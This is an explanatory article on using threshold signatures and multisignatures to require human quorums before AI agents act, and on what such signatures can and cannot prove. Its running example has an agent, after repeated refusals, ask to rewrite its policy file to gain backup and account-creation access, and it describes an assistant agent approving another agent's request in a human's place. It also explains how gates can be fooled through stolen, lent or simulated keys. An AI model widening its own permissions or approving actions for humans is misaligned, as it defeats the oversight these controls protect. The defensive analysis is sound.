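# What threshold signatures can and cannot prove about genuine human authorization

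## How quorums of key holders are used to approve AI actions

A threshold signature is a digital signature that requires at least m of n people to take part, each holding part of a secret. The older two-person rule similarly prevents any single official from launching a nuclear weapon or releasing a very large payment. In 2026, several companies and researchers applied the same idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on other computer systems. An agent may prepare a payment or a deletion, but a separate system holds the action back until enough people have approved it.

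A valid signature shows that the required keys were used. Those who rely on it usually want to know that several people freely and knowingly agreed to the action. Whether the signature is evidence of that depends on facts the mathematics doesn't cover, such as who had the keys and what the signers' screens displayed.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair consists of two linked numbers. A device picks the private key at random and keeps it secret, then computes from it a public key that can be shared freely. Working backwards from the public key to the private one would take an impractical amount of computation. To sign a message, the device combines it with the private key to produce a short string of data called a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if somebody has altered the message or signed it with a different key.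 The calculation uses no information about who unlocked the device, so the check gives the same result whoever it was.

Signing software usually signs a hash of a long document, which is a short string of fixed length that stands for the document. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits however long the input is. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. When the input is a full description of a proposed action, the hash is called an action digest. Computers can compare digests reliably, but a person can't tell what action a SHA-256 digest stands for by looking at its 64 characters.

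Under an m-of-n quorum, an action needs approval with at least m of n enrolled keys. Someone enrols a key by recording that it belongs to a named person, its holder. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief with two keys cannot act, and the organization can still act when two holders are ill or have lost their devices. Raising m increases the number of keys a thief needs but reduces the number of holders the organization can do without.

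Engineers can build such a rule in two ways. A multisignature, in the simplest sense, is a set of separate signatures, one per key, which the verifier checks and counts. The verifier can be a computer system before the action or an auditor afterwards. A threshold signature uses one public key for the whole group. Each holder has a key share, which is one of n secret numbers, and any m of the holders' devices can jointly calculate a single ordinary-looking signature. Unlike a multisignature, a threshold signature generally does not reveal which keys took part, so an organization that wants names has to keep a separate record. The limits on what a signature can prove about people apply to both, because each is evidence only that enough secret numbers went into a calculation.

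Joint approval can use ordinary digital signatures, without a threshold scheme. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol for recording which human authorized an agent's task. For joint approval, one person issues a signed token, a second person issues another that contains the first token's identifier, and the verifier checks both signatures and the link between the tokens.

### An example with five officers

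Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems. A policy file lists the databases the agent may read and the settings it may change. While moving the company's records to new storage, the agent is repeatedly refused permission. It asks to replace the policy file with a version that would let it write to the backups and create accounts for other programs. The company could restore the old file in minutes, but it could not undo what the agent had done in the meantime, such as deleting backups or copying data to an outside server, so it treats the change as irreversible. Five officers have enrolled keys: the chief technology officer, the head of security, the finance director, the general counsel and the head of operations. Three of them must sign the change to approve it.

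The request then goes through five steps, which closely follow the procedure that *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposed for payments and other operations by agents.

1. The agent writes the request as a structured record. It contains the type of action, the file in question, the full text of the new rules, the agent's identifier, the approval rule that applies and the time.
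2. The approval service puts the record into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, since the same content with different spacing would have a different hash. The SHA-256 hash of the standard form is the action digest.
3. The service sends each officer the request and a statement to sign. The statement contains the digest, a hash of the exact version of the approval rule, a random number for one-time use and a deadline. In Schrock's sample record the deadline falls fifteen minutes after issue.
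4. Each officer's device displays a description of the change. An officer who agrees unlocks the key with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs the hash of the statement. The chief technology officer, the head of security and the finance director do this. The general counsel is on a flight, and the head of operations has not opened the message.
5. The gate, which is the system that refuses to act without a valid quorum, computes the digest again from the change it is about to make. It checks the signatures against the enrolled public keys and confirms that three different keys signed before the deadline. It also confirms that nobody has already used this approval. Then it replaces the file.

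In the threshold version, the three officers' devices would use their key shares to produce one signature, and the gate would check it against the group's single public key.

Schrock considers the arrangement strongest when the system that performs the action also does the checking, and classes gates in intermediate software as weaker. In the example, the gate belongs in the access-control software that stores the policy file, because an agent with a direct route to the file could bypass a gate placed elsewhere.

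Schrock also lets the agent attach a reason for its request, in at most 280 characters, and the officers' signatures cover that text as well. The signatures do not show that the reason is true. If the agent writes that it needs the change to finish the storage migration, they show only that this claim was part of what the officers signed.

### Designs and products in 2026

Schrock's scheme is a proposal in an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it has no standing as a standard. The case for it is that ordinary approval records are weak evidence. Access systems usually authorize a session or a broad permission rather than one exact action. When a person does approve an action, the evidence is typically a click, stored in a database that the approval system's operator can edit, so an auditor must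 trust logs kept by the party under examination. In the July 2026 draft, Schrock wrote that no related standard produced a signature by a named human over the exact action. The August revision, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), claims only that the receipt is one such artifact. Schrock's companion draft, *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026), adds detailed rules for quorums. Each approver signs separately, so the result is a multisignature.

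*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design from November, requires a named human to approve every high-risk action, possibly on a different device from the agent's. The approver's key is stored in a passkey authenticator, a phone or hardware token of the kind used to log in without a password. The agent's keys stay in secure hardware that the language model cannot access.

A research prototype from October, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), tested whether a gate counts approvals correctly. The experimenters generated 1,000 approval events for each scenario. In one, an attacker held Alice's genuine key and forged Bob's signature with an unenrolled key, and the software rejected all 1,000 attempts. The software also has a check that stops an attacker from counting Alice's key twice. The experiment's stated aim was to confirm that an attacker must compromise at least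 k distinct "principals" to defeat a k-of-n rule. Since Alice and Bob were keys in a simulation, the result supports only the narrower conclusion that the attacker needs k enrolled keys, and it doesn't show whether those keys belong to k different people.

Working tools exist for cryptocurrency. Ledger (2026), which makes hardware devices that store cryptocurrency keys, released a preview of its Agent Stack in June after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents. One of its four components lets an agent propose and execute transactions from shared accounts, but the quorum rule and hardware signing still apply. The agent prepares a transaction on its own computer, and a person reads and confirms it on the signing device. A hijacked agent can therefore send the device a bad request but cannot make it sign. In an example from Ledger's documentation, an agent drafts a $200 currency purchase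 every Friday and queues each one for the owner to confirm. Ledger warns that the tools are in early development.

Other approval gates require a quorum of people but not their signatures. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source package that checks each agent action against a policy before the action runs. It includes approval workflows with quorum logic, which Microsoft offers as a defence against attacks that exploit people's trust in agents. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Approval Workflows*, a developer can require M of N reviewers to agree. In the tutorial, each approval is an entry in a queue with an email address in the approver field. If nobody answers within five minutes, the software refuses the action, although a developer can reverse that default.

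A second tutorial, Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, shows how little such an entry can prove. Its policy names the treasury and compliance teams as approvers for transfers, but a short function releases a $5,000 transfer by returning "approved" with the treasury team's email address. No human takes part, and compliance never answers. Microsoft labels this a shortcut for the demonstration and tells developers to call an outside service in real use. Still, the log entry would look the same if a treasury officer had spent an hour on the decision. A signature made with a key held only on the officer's device would at least rule out the possibility that this function had produced the approval on its own.

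AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a multi-party approval service for cloud administration in general, not specifically for AI agents. Approvers vote through a web portal. In February AWS (2026) began requiring each vote to include a six-digit code sent to the approver's registered email address. AWS added the code because an administrator of the login system could otherwise reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name.

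AWS's guidance for AI agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends letting agents read data without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against sending every action to a human, because tired reviewers approve whatever they receive. In one arrangement it describes, reviewers decide in an approval application, which then uses its own credentials to signal the waiting workflow to continue. Those credentials are evidence that the application sent the signal, but an auditor must rely on the application and its logs for any information about the reviewers.

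Reliable figures on how many organizations use signed human approvals are hard to find. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. That figure is more than a year old and concerns signatures by agents rather than people, so it is at best a rough sign of how new signed human approvals are.

### What a reader might conclude from a valid signature

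Some months after the policy file changed, a company auditor finds three valid signatures on the action digest, under keys enrolled to the chief technology officer, the head of security and the finance director. The auditor would naturally report that three officers approved the change, but that statement contains at least seven claims.

1. The holders used their keys. The finance director made the third signature, and not an assistant who had borrowed the phone or a malicious program running on it.
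2. The holders are different people. Nobody controlled two of the three keys under two names.
3. They saw the action. Each officer's screen described the rules that the gate later installed, including the access to the backups.
4. They understood it. The finance director realized, for instance, that an agent able to create accounts for other programs could use them to widen its own access.
5. They judged it separately. The chief technology officer did not sign merely because the head of security had, and the three did not all lean on the agent's one-sentence explanation.
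6. They were free to refuse. Nobody had threatened them, and a refusal would not have cost them their jobs.
7. They approved what the gate actually did. The change matched the one they had signed, and the facts behind their decision still held when the gate acted.

The signatures directly support only the claim that somebody or something used three enrolled keys to sign this digest. Schrock makes a similar distinction. A receipt in the base draft shows that the key enrolled for the identifier "jchen-controller" signed the action, but whoever runs the directory of approvers supplies the link between that identifier and a human called Jordan Chen.

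Most of the seven claims can fail independently. An officer can read a request carefully and still sign it under threat. Three officers who are attentive and under no pressure can all be wrong because they read the same false briefing. Some claims do depend on others, since nobody can understand a change that their screen never described. Adding signers helps with some claims far more than with others. Raising the company's threshold from three to four would force a thief to obtain one more key, but the auditor would learn almost nothing new from the fourth signature if the approval service had sent all five officers the same misleading description.

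## What a valid threshold signature establishes

The auditor can be most confident that enough enrolled keys signed the digest. That confidence rests on mathematics that can be shown in full with very small numbers. The same example shows why the auditor cannot learn anything about the people from the mathematics.

### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold schemes usually split the private key by Shamir sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. For a 2-of-3 quorum, a dealer (normally a program) picks a random line whose height at position 0 is the private key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 get the line's height at positions 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

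The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 11, 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. If the private key is 7 and the line is 7 + 3i, where i is the position, the shares at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. These numbers are far too small to be secure because anyone could try all eleven possible keys in a few seconds. One of the groups of numbers used in practice has slightly more than 2<sup>252</sup> members.

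Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the share alone. A height of 10 at position 1 fits a key of 7 with a slope of 3, a key of 0 with a slope of 10, and every other possible key with exactly one slope. Two holders can recover the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight of holder i is j/(j − i), where j is the other holder's position. Holders 1 and 2 have weights 2 and −1, and 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 have weights 7 and 5. The first weight is 3/2, which equals 7 modulo 11 because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3. The weighted shares add up to 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is also 7 modulo 11.

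The company's 3-of-5 rule would need a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to fix.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST lets the holders of key shares sign together without rebuilding the key. If they pooled their shares to rebuild it, the computer that rebuilt it could sign alone from then on. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies the protocol. An internet research group backs the document, but it is not a standard.

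FROST produces an ordinary Schnorr signature. In the single-signer version, the device picks a random number r, called a nonce, which it uses only once. It computes a public commitment R from r, the same way it would compute a public key from a private one. It then hashes R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes the response z = r + c × s, where s is the private key. The signature consists of R and z.

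FROST spreads this calculation over several devices:

1. Each participating device picks two nonces and sends commitments to both of them to a coordinator, a program that relays messages and holds no secrets.
2. The coordinator sends every device the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each device hashes the message, the list, the group's public key and its own number. It multiplies its second nonce by the result and adds its first nonce. This ties the combined nonce to one message and one set of participants, which blocks a kind of forgery that affected earlier schemes.
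4. Each device computes the challenge and sends back its combined nonce plus challenge × weight × share.
5. The coordinator adds up the responses. Since the weighted shares add up to the private key, the total is exactly r + c × s, where r is the sum of the combined nonces.

Suppose that in the toy example two devices contribute nonces of 1 and 3, a total of 4, and that the challenge is 5. A single signer with the whole key would respond with 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Every pair of holders gets the same answer:

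| Holders | Weights (modulo 11) | Individual responses | Total (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 and 5 | 10 and 7 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 9 and 8 | 6 |

The verifier checks the signature with a public key. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, so the public key in the toy example can be 2<sup>7</sup> modulo 23, which is 13. The commitment is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. The verifier computes 2<sup>6</sup>, which is 18 modulo 23, and compares it with 16 × 13<sup>5</sup>, which is also 18, so the signature is valid. The verifier never handles the private key or a share, and the check does not depend on which pair signed.

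Reusing a nonce removes this protection. Suppose holder 1's device, signing with holder 2, used the nonce 1 for a challenge of 5 and again for a challenge of 6. Its responses would be 2 and 0. Subtracting one from the other cancels the nonce and leaves an equation whose only solution is the share, 10. An eavesdropper could therefore get the share without touching the holder's device. FROST's second nonce adds another unknown, so the eavesdropper would need three such responses instead of two.

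### Unforgeability as a game

Cryptographers define signature forgery through an imaginary game against an adversary. *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures* (Bellare, Crites and colleagues, 2022) sets out this game for a scheme that needs m of n shares.

1. The adversary names the holders it wants to corrupt, who must number fewer than m. It also controls the coordinator.
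2. The game generates the keys and gives the adversary the public key and the corrupted holders' shares.
3. The adversary can ask any remaining device for commitments and for its part of a signature, on any message, as often as it likes.
4. The adversary outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid and it did not obtain that signature legitimately.

A scheme is unforgeable if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

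The difficult part is defining "legitimately." Under most earlier definitions, a signature did not count as a forgery if even one uncorrupted device had helped to sign the message. Suppose a thief has stolen the finance director's share in the 3-of-5 company and gets the head of security's device to sign a harmful policy. If the thief could turn those two contributions into a full signature, it would not count as a forgery. Bellare and colleagues call this level 0 of five. At level 1, a signature produced by an adversary with c stolen shares is a forgery unless at least m − c other devices signed the message. In the example, that means one more device besides the head of security's. Level 2 also requires those devices to have answered the same request. Levels 3 and 4 add stricter rules about which of the devices named in the request must have answered.

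Bellare and colleagues proved that the original FROST design, which the RFC follows, meets level 3. A faster variant reaches only level 2, and the RFC recommends against it. The gap between levels 0 and 1 is modest for a small quorum. The proof connecting them multiplies the bound on the adversary's chance of success by at most the number of ways to choose m − 1 holders from n, which is 10 for a 3-of-5 rule.

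Researchers still disagree somewhat over the definitions. *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes* (Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao, 2024) gives a counterexample to the claim that level 4 always implies level 3, and repairs the ranking by strengthening level 4. Models also differ on whether the adversary must choose its victims at the start. Real attackers can steal one officer's share and use what they learn to pick the next target, which cryptographers call adaptive corruption. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves FROST secure against such attackers under various assumptions. According to *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the proof for the full number of corruptions depends on the difficulty of a newly defined search problem. *On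 the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) reports that no unmodified variant of FROST can do without such an assumption.

This matters more for a network of hundreds of signers than for five officers. A standard proof technique is to guess in advance which holders the attacker will corrupt, which weakens the bound by a factor of 2<sup>n</sup> for n holders, or only 32 for five.

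The most important feature of the game for an auditor is that an uncorrupted signing device signs any message the adversary sends it. At no step does anyone read the message or decide whether to agree to it. A scheme can therefore be unforgeable even if its users sign everything they receive. An adversary who obtains three contributions by deceiving three officers has not won, because under the game's rules the resulting signature was obtained legitimately.

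### What follows, and on which assumptions

Suppose there is a valid signature on the digest and a thief had copied c of the company's five shares. If c was three or more, the thief had enough shares to make the signature. If c was less than three, at least 3 − c other devices must have signed this digest, unless the thief forged the signature with too few shares, which should be practically impossible. Barring such a forgery, at least three shares were used on this exact digest, counting both the thief's copies and the other devices' shares.

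The argument fails if any of these assumptions does:

- **Nobody kept the whole key.** When a dealer creates the shares, the dealer briefly knows the private key and must delete it. A dealer who kept a copy could sign without using any shares. The holders' devices can instead generate the shares jointly, so that the key never exists in one place, but that procedure then has to be secure.
- **The underlying problem is hard.** Computing a private key from a public one is called the discrete logarithm problem. The proof for FROST needs a stronger version, in which the attacker gets the answers to some instances of the problem and still can't solve even one more.
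- **The hash functions behave like random functions.** The proof treats them that way. If the devices sign a digest instead of the full action, finding two actions with the same digest must also be infeasible.
- **The nonces are random and used only once.**
- **The devices run the protocol correctly and do not leak secrets,** for instance through small differences in how long a calculation takes.
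- **The verifier has the right public key** and computes the digest from the right action.

The RFC leaves the choice of what a device should check before signing to each application. Connolly and colleagues recommend such checks so that devices do not sign arbitrary messages, for example by confirming that a cryptocurrency transaction is properly formed and that the relevant people intend it. A program can check a transaction's form by itself, but checking what people intend requires information from another source.

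### Why no test on the signature can detect a thief

Either the company's officers or a thief could have produced a valid signature on the policy change. The chief technology officer, the head of security and the finance director could have met for an hour, read the new rules line by line and signed. Or a thief could have copied their shares and run the same signing software on a laptop while they were asleep.

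The signing program takes the shares, the message, the public key and fresh random numbers as inputs. The first three are the same in both histories, and the program draws the random numbers in the same way each time, so the resulting signatures have exactly the same probability distribution. In the toy example, holders 1 and 2 produce the response 6, and so does a thief who uses shares 10 and 2 with the same nonces.

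A test that uses only the public key, the message and the signature cannot distinguish the officers from a thief. Its inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so it would return "thief" equally often in both. A test that flagged 90% of thefts would also flag 90% of signatures from genuine quorums. The positive result depends on certain problems being hard to solve, but this negative result would hold even for an auditor who could solve any of them.

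The likelihood ratio between the two histories is 1, so if the auditor thought beforehand that a theft was a hundred times less likely than a real meeting, the auditor should still think so after checking the signature. The valid signature is still strong evidence against other explanations, such as an employee with only one share or a database administrator who edited the approval log.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) models a bitcoin owner who chooses how many keys are needed to spend his money. An attacker who gets that many keys, whichever ones, can spend it exactly as the owner can. When both have enough keys, the model gives each an even chance of getting the money.

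The argument covers only the signature. The two histories would probably differ in when the devices connected, their network addresses and the building's door records, all of which an auditor can use. A holder could also deliberately depart from the normal program, for example by hiding a signal in the choice of nonce. Using a multisignature doesn't avoid the problem. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, distinguish threshold signatures that identify all their signers from those that reveal nothing about them. But a signature that identifies its signers does so by their keys, so it will identify the finance director if the thief uses the finance director's key.

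### Adding "I have read and understood this"

The company could state the missing facts in the message by adding the words "I have read and understood this change and approve it freely" to every request, so that the signatures cover them.

The positive and negative results both apply to the new message. A valid signature shows that at least three shares were used to sign it, but the thief can sign it as easily as the original, so the added words do not change the odds of a meeting versus a theft. A further sentence declaring the previous one sincere would have the same defect. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* acknowledges a related limit in its own scheme, where a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the signature will still verify.

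An officer who notices the sentence might slow down, and one who signed it without reading the change might find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Both effects depend on the officer having seen the sentence, which the signature cannot prove.

A signed statement is stronger evidence if the key can sign it only after something else has happened. For example, if a sealed device used its key only after displaying the full text and receiving a button press, a signature would be evidence of both events, provided that the device worked as described and nobody had copied the key out of it. *I-HITL (2026)* contains a formal proof of this kind. In one version, a trusted device sends the person a fresh random code over a confidential channel and signs a message only if that code comes back with it. An attacker never learns the code, so every valid signature corresponds to a message that the person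 approved. This conclusion is much stronger than anything in the RFC, but it also assumes that the device is trustworthy, that the channel to the person is secure, and that the verifier obtained the device's true public key at enrolment. The proof also treats approval as a yes-or-no value, which would be "yes" even for a person who returned the code without thinking.

A signature can also come with evidence about the action itself. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI (2026)* describes an ordinary signature as evidence that the sender "knew a certain key", and proposes that an AI agent also supply a compact proof that its action meets a formal specification. The company could use such a proof to show that the new policy file gives no access to the backups. The officers would then have less to check, but the proof would not be evidence of what they understood.

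### From "the key says" to "the person says"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a logic that makes the step from keys to people explicit. In this logic, a principal is anything that can be the source of a request, including a person, a machine or a key. "A says s" means that a computer may proceed as though A had made the statement s. "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, the computer may conclude that B says it too.

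A person can't communicate with a program directly. Something always lies in between, such as a keyboard, a network connection or a key, and the logic calls it a channel. Only channels make statements to a computer directly, so the computer has to infer every statement by a person. For the finance director's signature on the policy change, the inference runs as follows:

1. The finance director's key says "install this policy". The verifier establishes this by checking the signature.
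2. The enrolment office's key says "this key speaks for the finance director". This is the certificate that the office issued when it enrolled her.
3. The enrolment office's key speaks for the finance director. The company simply assumes this.
4. The finance director's key therefore speaks for the finance director. This follows from a theorem that the paper calls the handoff rule: a principal that already speaks for someone can authorize another principal to do so.
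5. The finance director therefore says "install this policy".

The last step goes from "the key says" to "the person says", and cryptography directly supports only the first of these statements. The assumption about the enrolment office looks surprisingly strong, since it lets the office speak for every officer. Lampson and colleagues defend it by arguing that an office trusted to certify an officer's key already has this power, because it could certify a key of its own in that officer's name. They also acknowledge that a claim of the form "this key speaks for that principal" can't always be proved. They assume it for one of the channels in their own system, because it depends partly on "prudent behavior" by the parties who must keep the keys secret.

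The logic represents joint approval with a single principal, "A and B", that says whatever both A and B say, so the verifier can run the five steps for each officer and combine the results. With a threshold signature, though, the verifier can conclude only that the group says "install this policy".

The logic also covers quoting, in which A says that B says something. A may be mistaken or lying. In the first version of Dalugoda's delegation protocol, the issuer of a task uses its own key to sign the record of each later step, and the agents do not sign, so each record is the issuer quoting an agent. Dalugoda acknowledges that a record shows only that the issuer recorded the step, and plans to give the agents their own keys. The approval application in AWS's guidance is likewise quoting the reviewers, because it signals a decision with its own credentials.

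"Says" in this logic is weaker than the everyday word. Lampson and colleagues note that when A says s, A "may never have seen s". Under the rules, a principal also says everything that follows logically from its statements. Suppose the finance director says that the agent may create accounts for other programs, and also says that anything able to create accounts can widen its own access. According to the logic, she then says that the agent can widen its own access, though the real finance director may never have put the two statements together.

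The auditor would need a further premise to infer "the finance director believes this change is safe" from "the finance director says it is safe", for instance that she signs such statements only when she understands them and thinks they are true. The logic contains no such rule. Evidence for the premise has to come from what her screen showed, her working conditions and her past decisions.

### What the signature does contribute

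An auditor can use a valid threshold signature to answer several questions that an ordinary approval log leaves unanswered. If anyone changes the text of the request after it is signed, the signature check fails. If there is a dispute about what the devices signed, the auditor can compute the digest of the archived policy file and compare it with the signed digest.

The threshold also prevents anyone with fewer than m shares from signing alone, including an employee entitled to one of them. If a thief had a 10% chance of stealing any given share, independently of the others, the thief would succeed 10% of the time against a single key but less than 1% of the time against a 3-of-5 quorum. The improvement depends on the thefts being independent. If all five officers kept their shares in the same cloud account, a thief with that account's password could steal enough shares to sign.

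Finally, the signature is a record that people can check later and elsewhere. Lampson and colleagues note that a signed message can be kept in untrusted storage without losing its value, and that anyone who receives a forwarded copy can be as sure of its source as the original recipient. The auditor therefore does not have to trust the operator of the approval database, as they would with the click-based approvals that Schrock criticized. With a multisignature, the auditor also knows which three officers to question first.

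The record may not remain reliable forever. Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Digital Signatures* that a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, and FROST is not designed to resist this. Anyone who computed the company's private key this way could sign a new policy and backdate it. An organization that expects to rely on its approvals for decades would need independent evidence that each signature existed before such attacks became possible, such as a copy deposited with an outside archive at the time of signing.

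## Whether the enrolled holder used the key

One of the three signatures on the policy change was made with the finance director's key. The auditor has to find out whether she used it herself. The other two signatures don't help, since their holders may never have spoken to her.

### How a key can sign without its holder

If the finance director keeps her private key in a file on her laptop, anyone who copies the file can sign as her from another computer. She may not notice, because she still has her own copy. *Agent Authenticator* describes several recent thefts of this kind. In 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a package that programmers use to build software, and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code ran AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets. The attackers wanted developers' credentials, but the same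 code could also have read an approval key from a file.

Organizations also leave secrets exposed. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid.

Signed-approval protocols tend to leave this problem to their users. Dalugoda excludes attackers who have the issuer's private key, treating key compromise as a problem of operational security, not of the protocol. The protocol has an optional field for a credential showing that the issuer is human. But its tokens are not encrypted, so unless the verifier demands fresh proof each time, a thief with the key might copy the credential from an earlier token.

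Malware on the laptop can obtain signatures without copying the key if it can send requests to the signing software while the key is unlocked. Holders also lend their keys. The finance director might give an assistant her phone and PIN before a holiday so that payments don't pile up. Even if the assistant decides exactly as the director would have, an auditor who reports that the director approved the change would be wrong.

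An AI agent can also operate the holder's device. Suppose the finance director uses an assistant program that reads her screen, moves the pointer and types. She asks it to clear her notifications, which include the request to change the policy file. If approval takes only a click, the program can approve the request while clearing the notifications, and one AI agent will have authorized another. No one has stolen or lent anything, and the program need not be malicious.

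### What a hardware key adds

Schrock's draft classifies approvers' keys by who controls them. Class A keys, which Schrock recommends, are hardware keys held in a chip that signs data but does not release the key. Class B keys are held in software on the approver's own device. In class C, the operator of the approval service logs the approver in and then signs on their behalf. Schrock tells verifiers to treat a class C signature as a statement by the operator.

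Class A keys sign through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. W3C (2025), the consortium that publishes it, set out the procedure in a draft of the third version, which became a completed standard in 2026, according to the blog self issued. An approval works as follows:

1. The approval service sends a challenge. In Schrock's scheme this is the hash of the statement the officer is to sign.
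2. The browser records the challenge together with the web address of the page that asked for the signature. Because the browser supplies the address, a fake approval site cannot collect a signature that the real one would accept.
3. The authenticator, a phone or hardware token, checks for a person. It then writes at least 37 bytes of its own data: a 32-byte hash of the site's domain name, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter.
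4. The authenticator signs these bytes together with a hash of the browser's record.

An authenticator's signature counter can reveal a copied key, because two copies in use will eventually report numbers out of order. However, some authenticators leave the counter at zero, so it can't reveal a copy.

Two of the flags concern the person. "User present" means that the device detected a simple physical interaction, usually a touch. Cappalli (2025), an editor of the standard, confirmed that WebAuthn does not allow silent authentication, and Waite (2024) noted that the signing procedure always requires presence. "User verified" means that the device also checked a fingerprint, a face, a PIN or something similar. Schrock requires this flag for class A approvals.

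W3C describes the result as proving "the presence and consent of the user who registered" the key, but the standard's own definitions support a weaker claim. A touch shows that someone touched the device, and a correct PIN shows that someone knew the PIN. W3C acknowledges that several people may know a device's PIN or enrol their fingerprints on it, so the "same user" on two occasions may be two different people. The flag is a single bit, so it doesn't record whether the device checked a finger or a PIN.

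| How someone misuses the key | Key in an unencrypted file | Hardware token, touch only | Hardware token, touch and PIN | Hardware token, fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware copies it | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A thief takes the device | Works | Works | Needs the PIN | Needs an enrolled finger or the backup PIN |
| An assistant borrows the device | Works | Works | Needs the PIN | Needs an enrolled finger or the backup PIN |
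| An AI agent operates the holder's computer | Works | Needs someone to touch the token | Needs the PIN and someone to touch the token | Needs someone with an enrolled finger or the backup PIN |

Hardware is therefore a very good defence against remote copying but a poor one against lending. It also makes it much harder for an agent to act alone, as long as the agent can't control the check. A PIN is weak protection because many tokens have people type it on the computer's keyboard, where malware can record it. A required physical touch on the token matters more. If a password manager stores the passkey and asks for confirmation in a window on the same computer, an agent that controls the pointer may be able to confirm the request itself.

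The flags are only as reliable as the device that sets them. The standard includes virtual authenticators, programs for testing websites, which a developer can configure so that the presence and verification checks always succeed. If the company had enrolled a key from a program configured this way, every signature from that key would carry both flags, even if nobody was present. Under the W3C standard, authenticators are responsible for obtaining consent and can prove their properties through attestation, typically a signed statement that identifies the model of the device. Schrock recommends collecting this statement at enrolment but doesn't require it. Without it, the auditor cannot tell a hardware token from a program imitating one.

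Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so a thief who takes over the account may obtain the key. One of the authenticator's flags marks keys that can be backed up this way, so a gate can reject them.

Even a genuine, attested token signs whatever request reaches it. According to *Agent Authenticator*, most desktop operating systems can't certify which program asked for a signature. Malware could send the policy change to the token just as the finance director was about to touch it to log in to something else. She would then have used the key herself, but without seeing that she was approving the policy change.

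These flags are also harder to combine with a threshold signature than with a multisignature, because each officer's WebAuthn signature carries its own flags and a single FROST signature cannot carry them. A company that uses FROST would have to collect evidence of a touch or a PIN from each device and store it with the signature.

### Renting out a key that nobody can copy

Secure hardware can also help a holder hand over control of a key. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. If a program generates a key there and never releases it, the program's rules determine who may use the key and for what. Cryptographers call this key encumbrance.

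*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a working cryptocurrency wallet built on this principle. The wallet creates the private key, and the person who requested it becomes its access manager but never learns it. Nobody can sign anything before the manager grants someone a limited right, such as signing votes on one proposal until Friday. The wallet then signs that person's message only if the grant, and every broader grant from which it derives, allows it. The manager cannot withdraw the right or use it herself before it expires.

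This last restriction makes rental possible between strangers. A vote buyer wants to be sure the seller can't cast a different vote afterwards, and the seller doesn't want to hand over the whole account. Austgen and colleagues wrote a vote-buying program that transfers the voting right and reserves the payment in a single step, so neither side can cheat the other, while outsiders see only an ordinary signature.

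Setting up the wallet's spending policy cost about five cents, and adding a further grant cost less than a tenth of a cent. Payments were slow because the wallet waited for proof that the blockchain had recorded each payment before releasing the next. In 160 trials, the wait averaged 49 seconds with the weakest standard of proof and more than 17 minutes with the strongest. An approval that spends no cryptocurrency would not need this check.

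Austgen and colleagues also tested the idea on a credential meant for one person. The company Flashbots had issued its employees non-transferable digital tokens and agreed to issue one to an address whose key was inside the wallet. The researchers could have upgraded the wallet to sell access to the token, but gave the key to a real employee instead. Because Flashbots knew about the experiment, the test showed that the arrangement was technically possible, but not whether an unsuspecting issuer would have noticed it.

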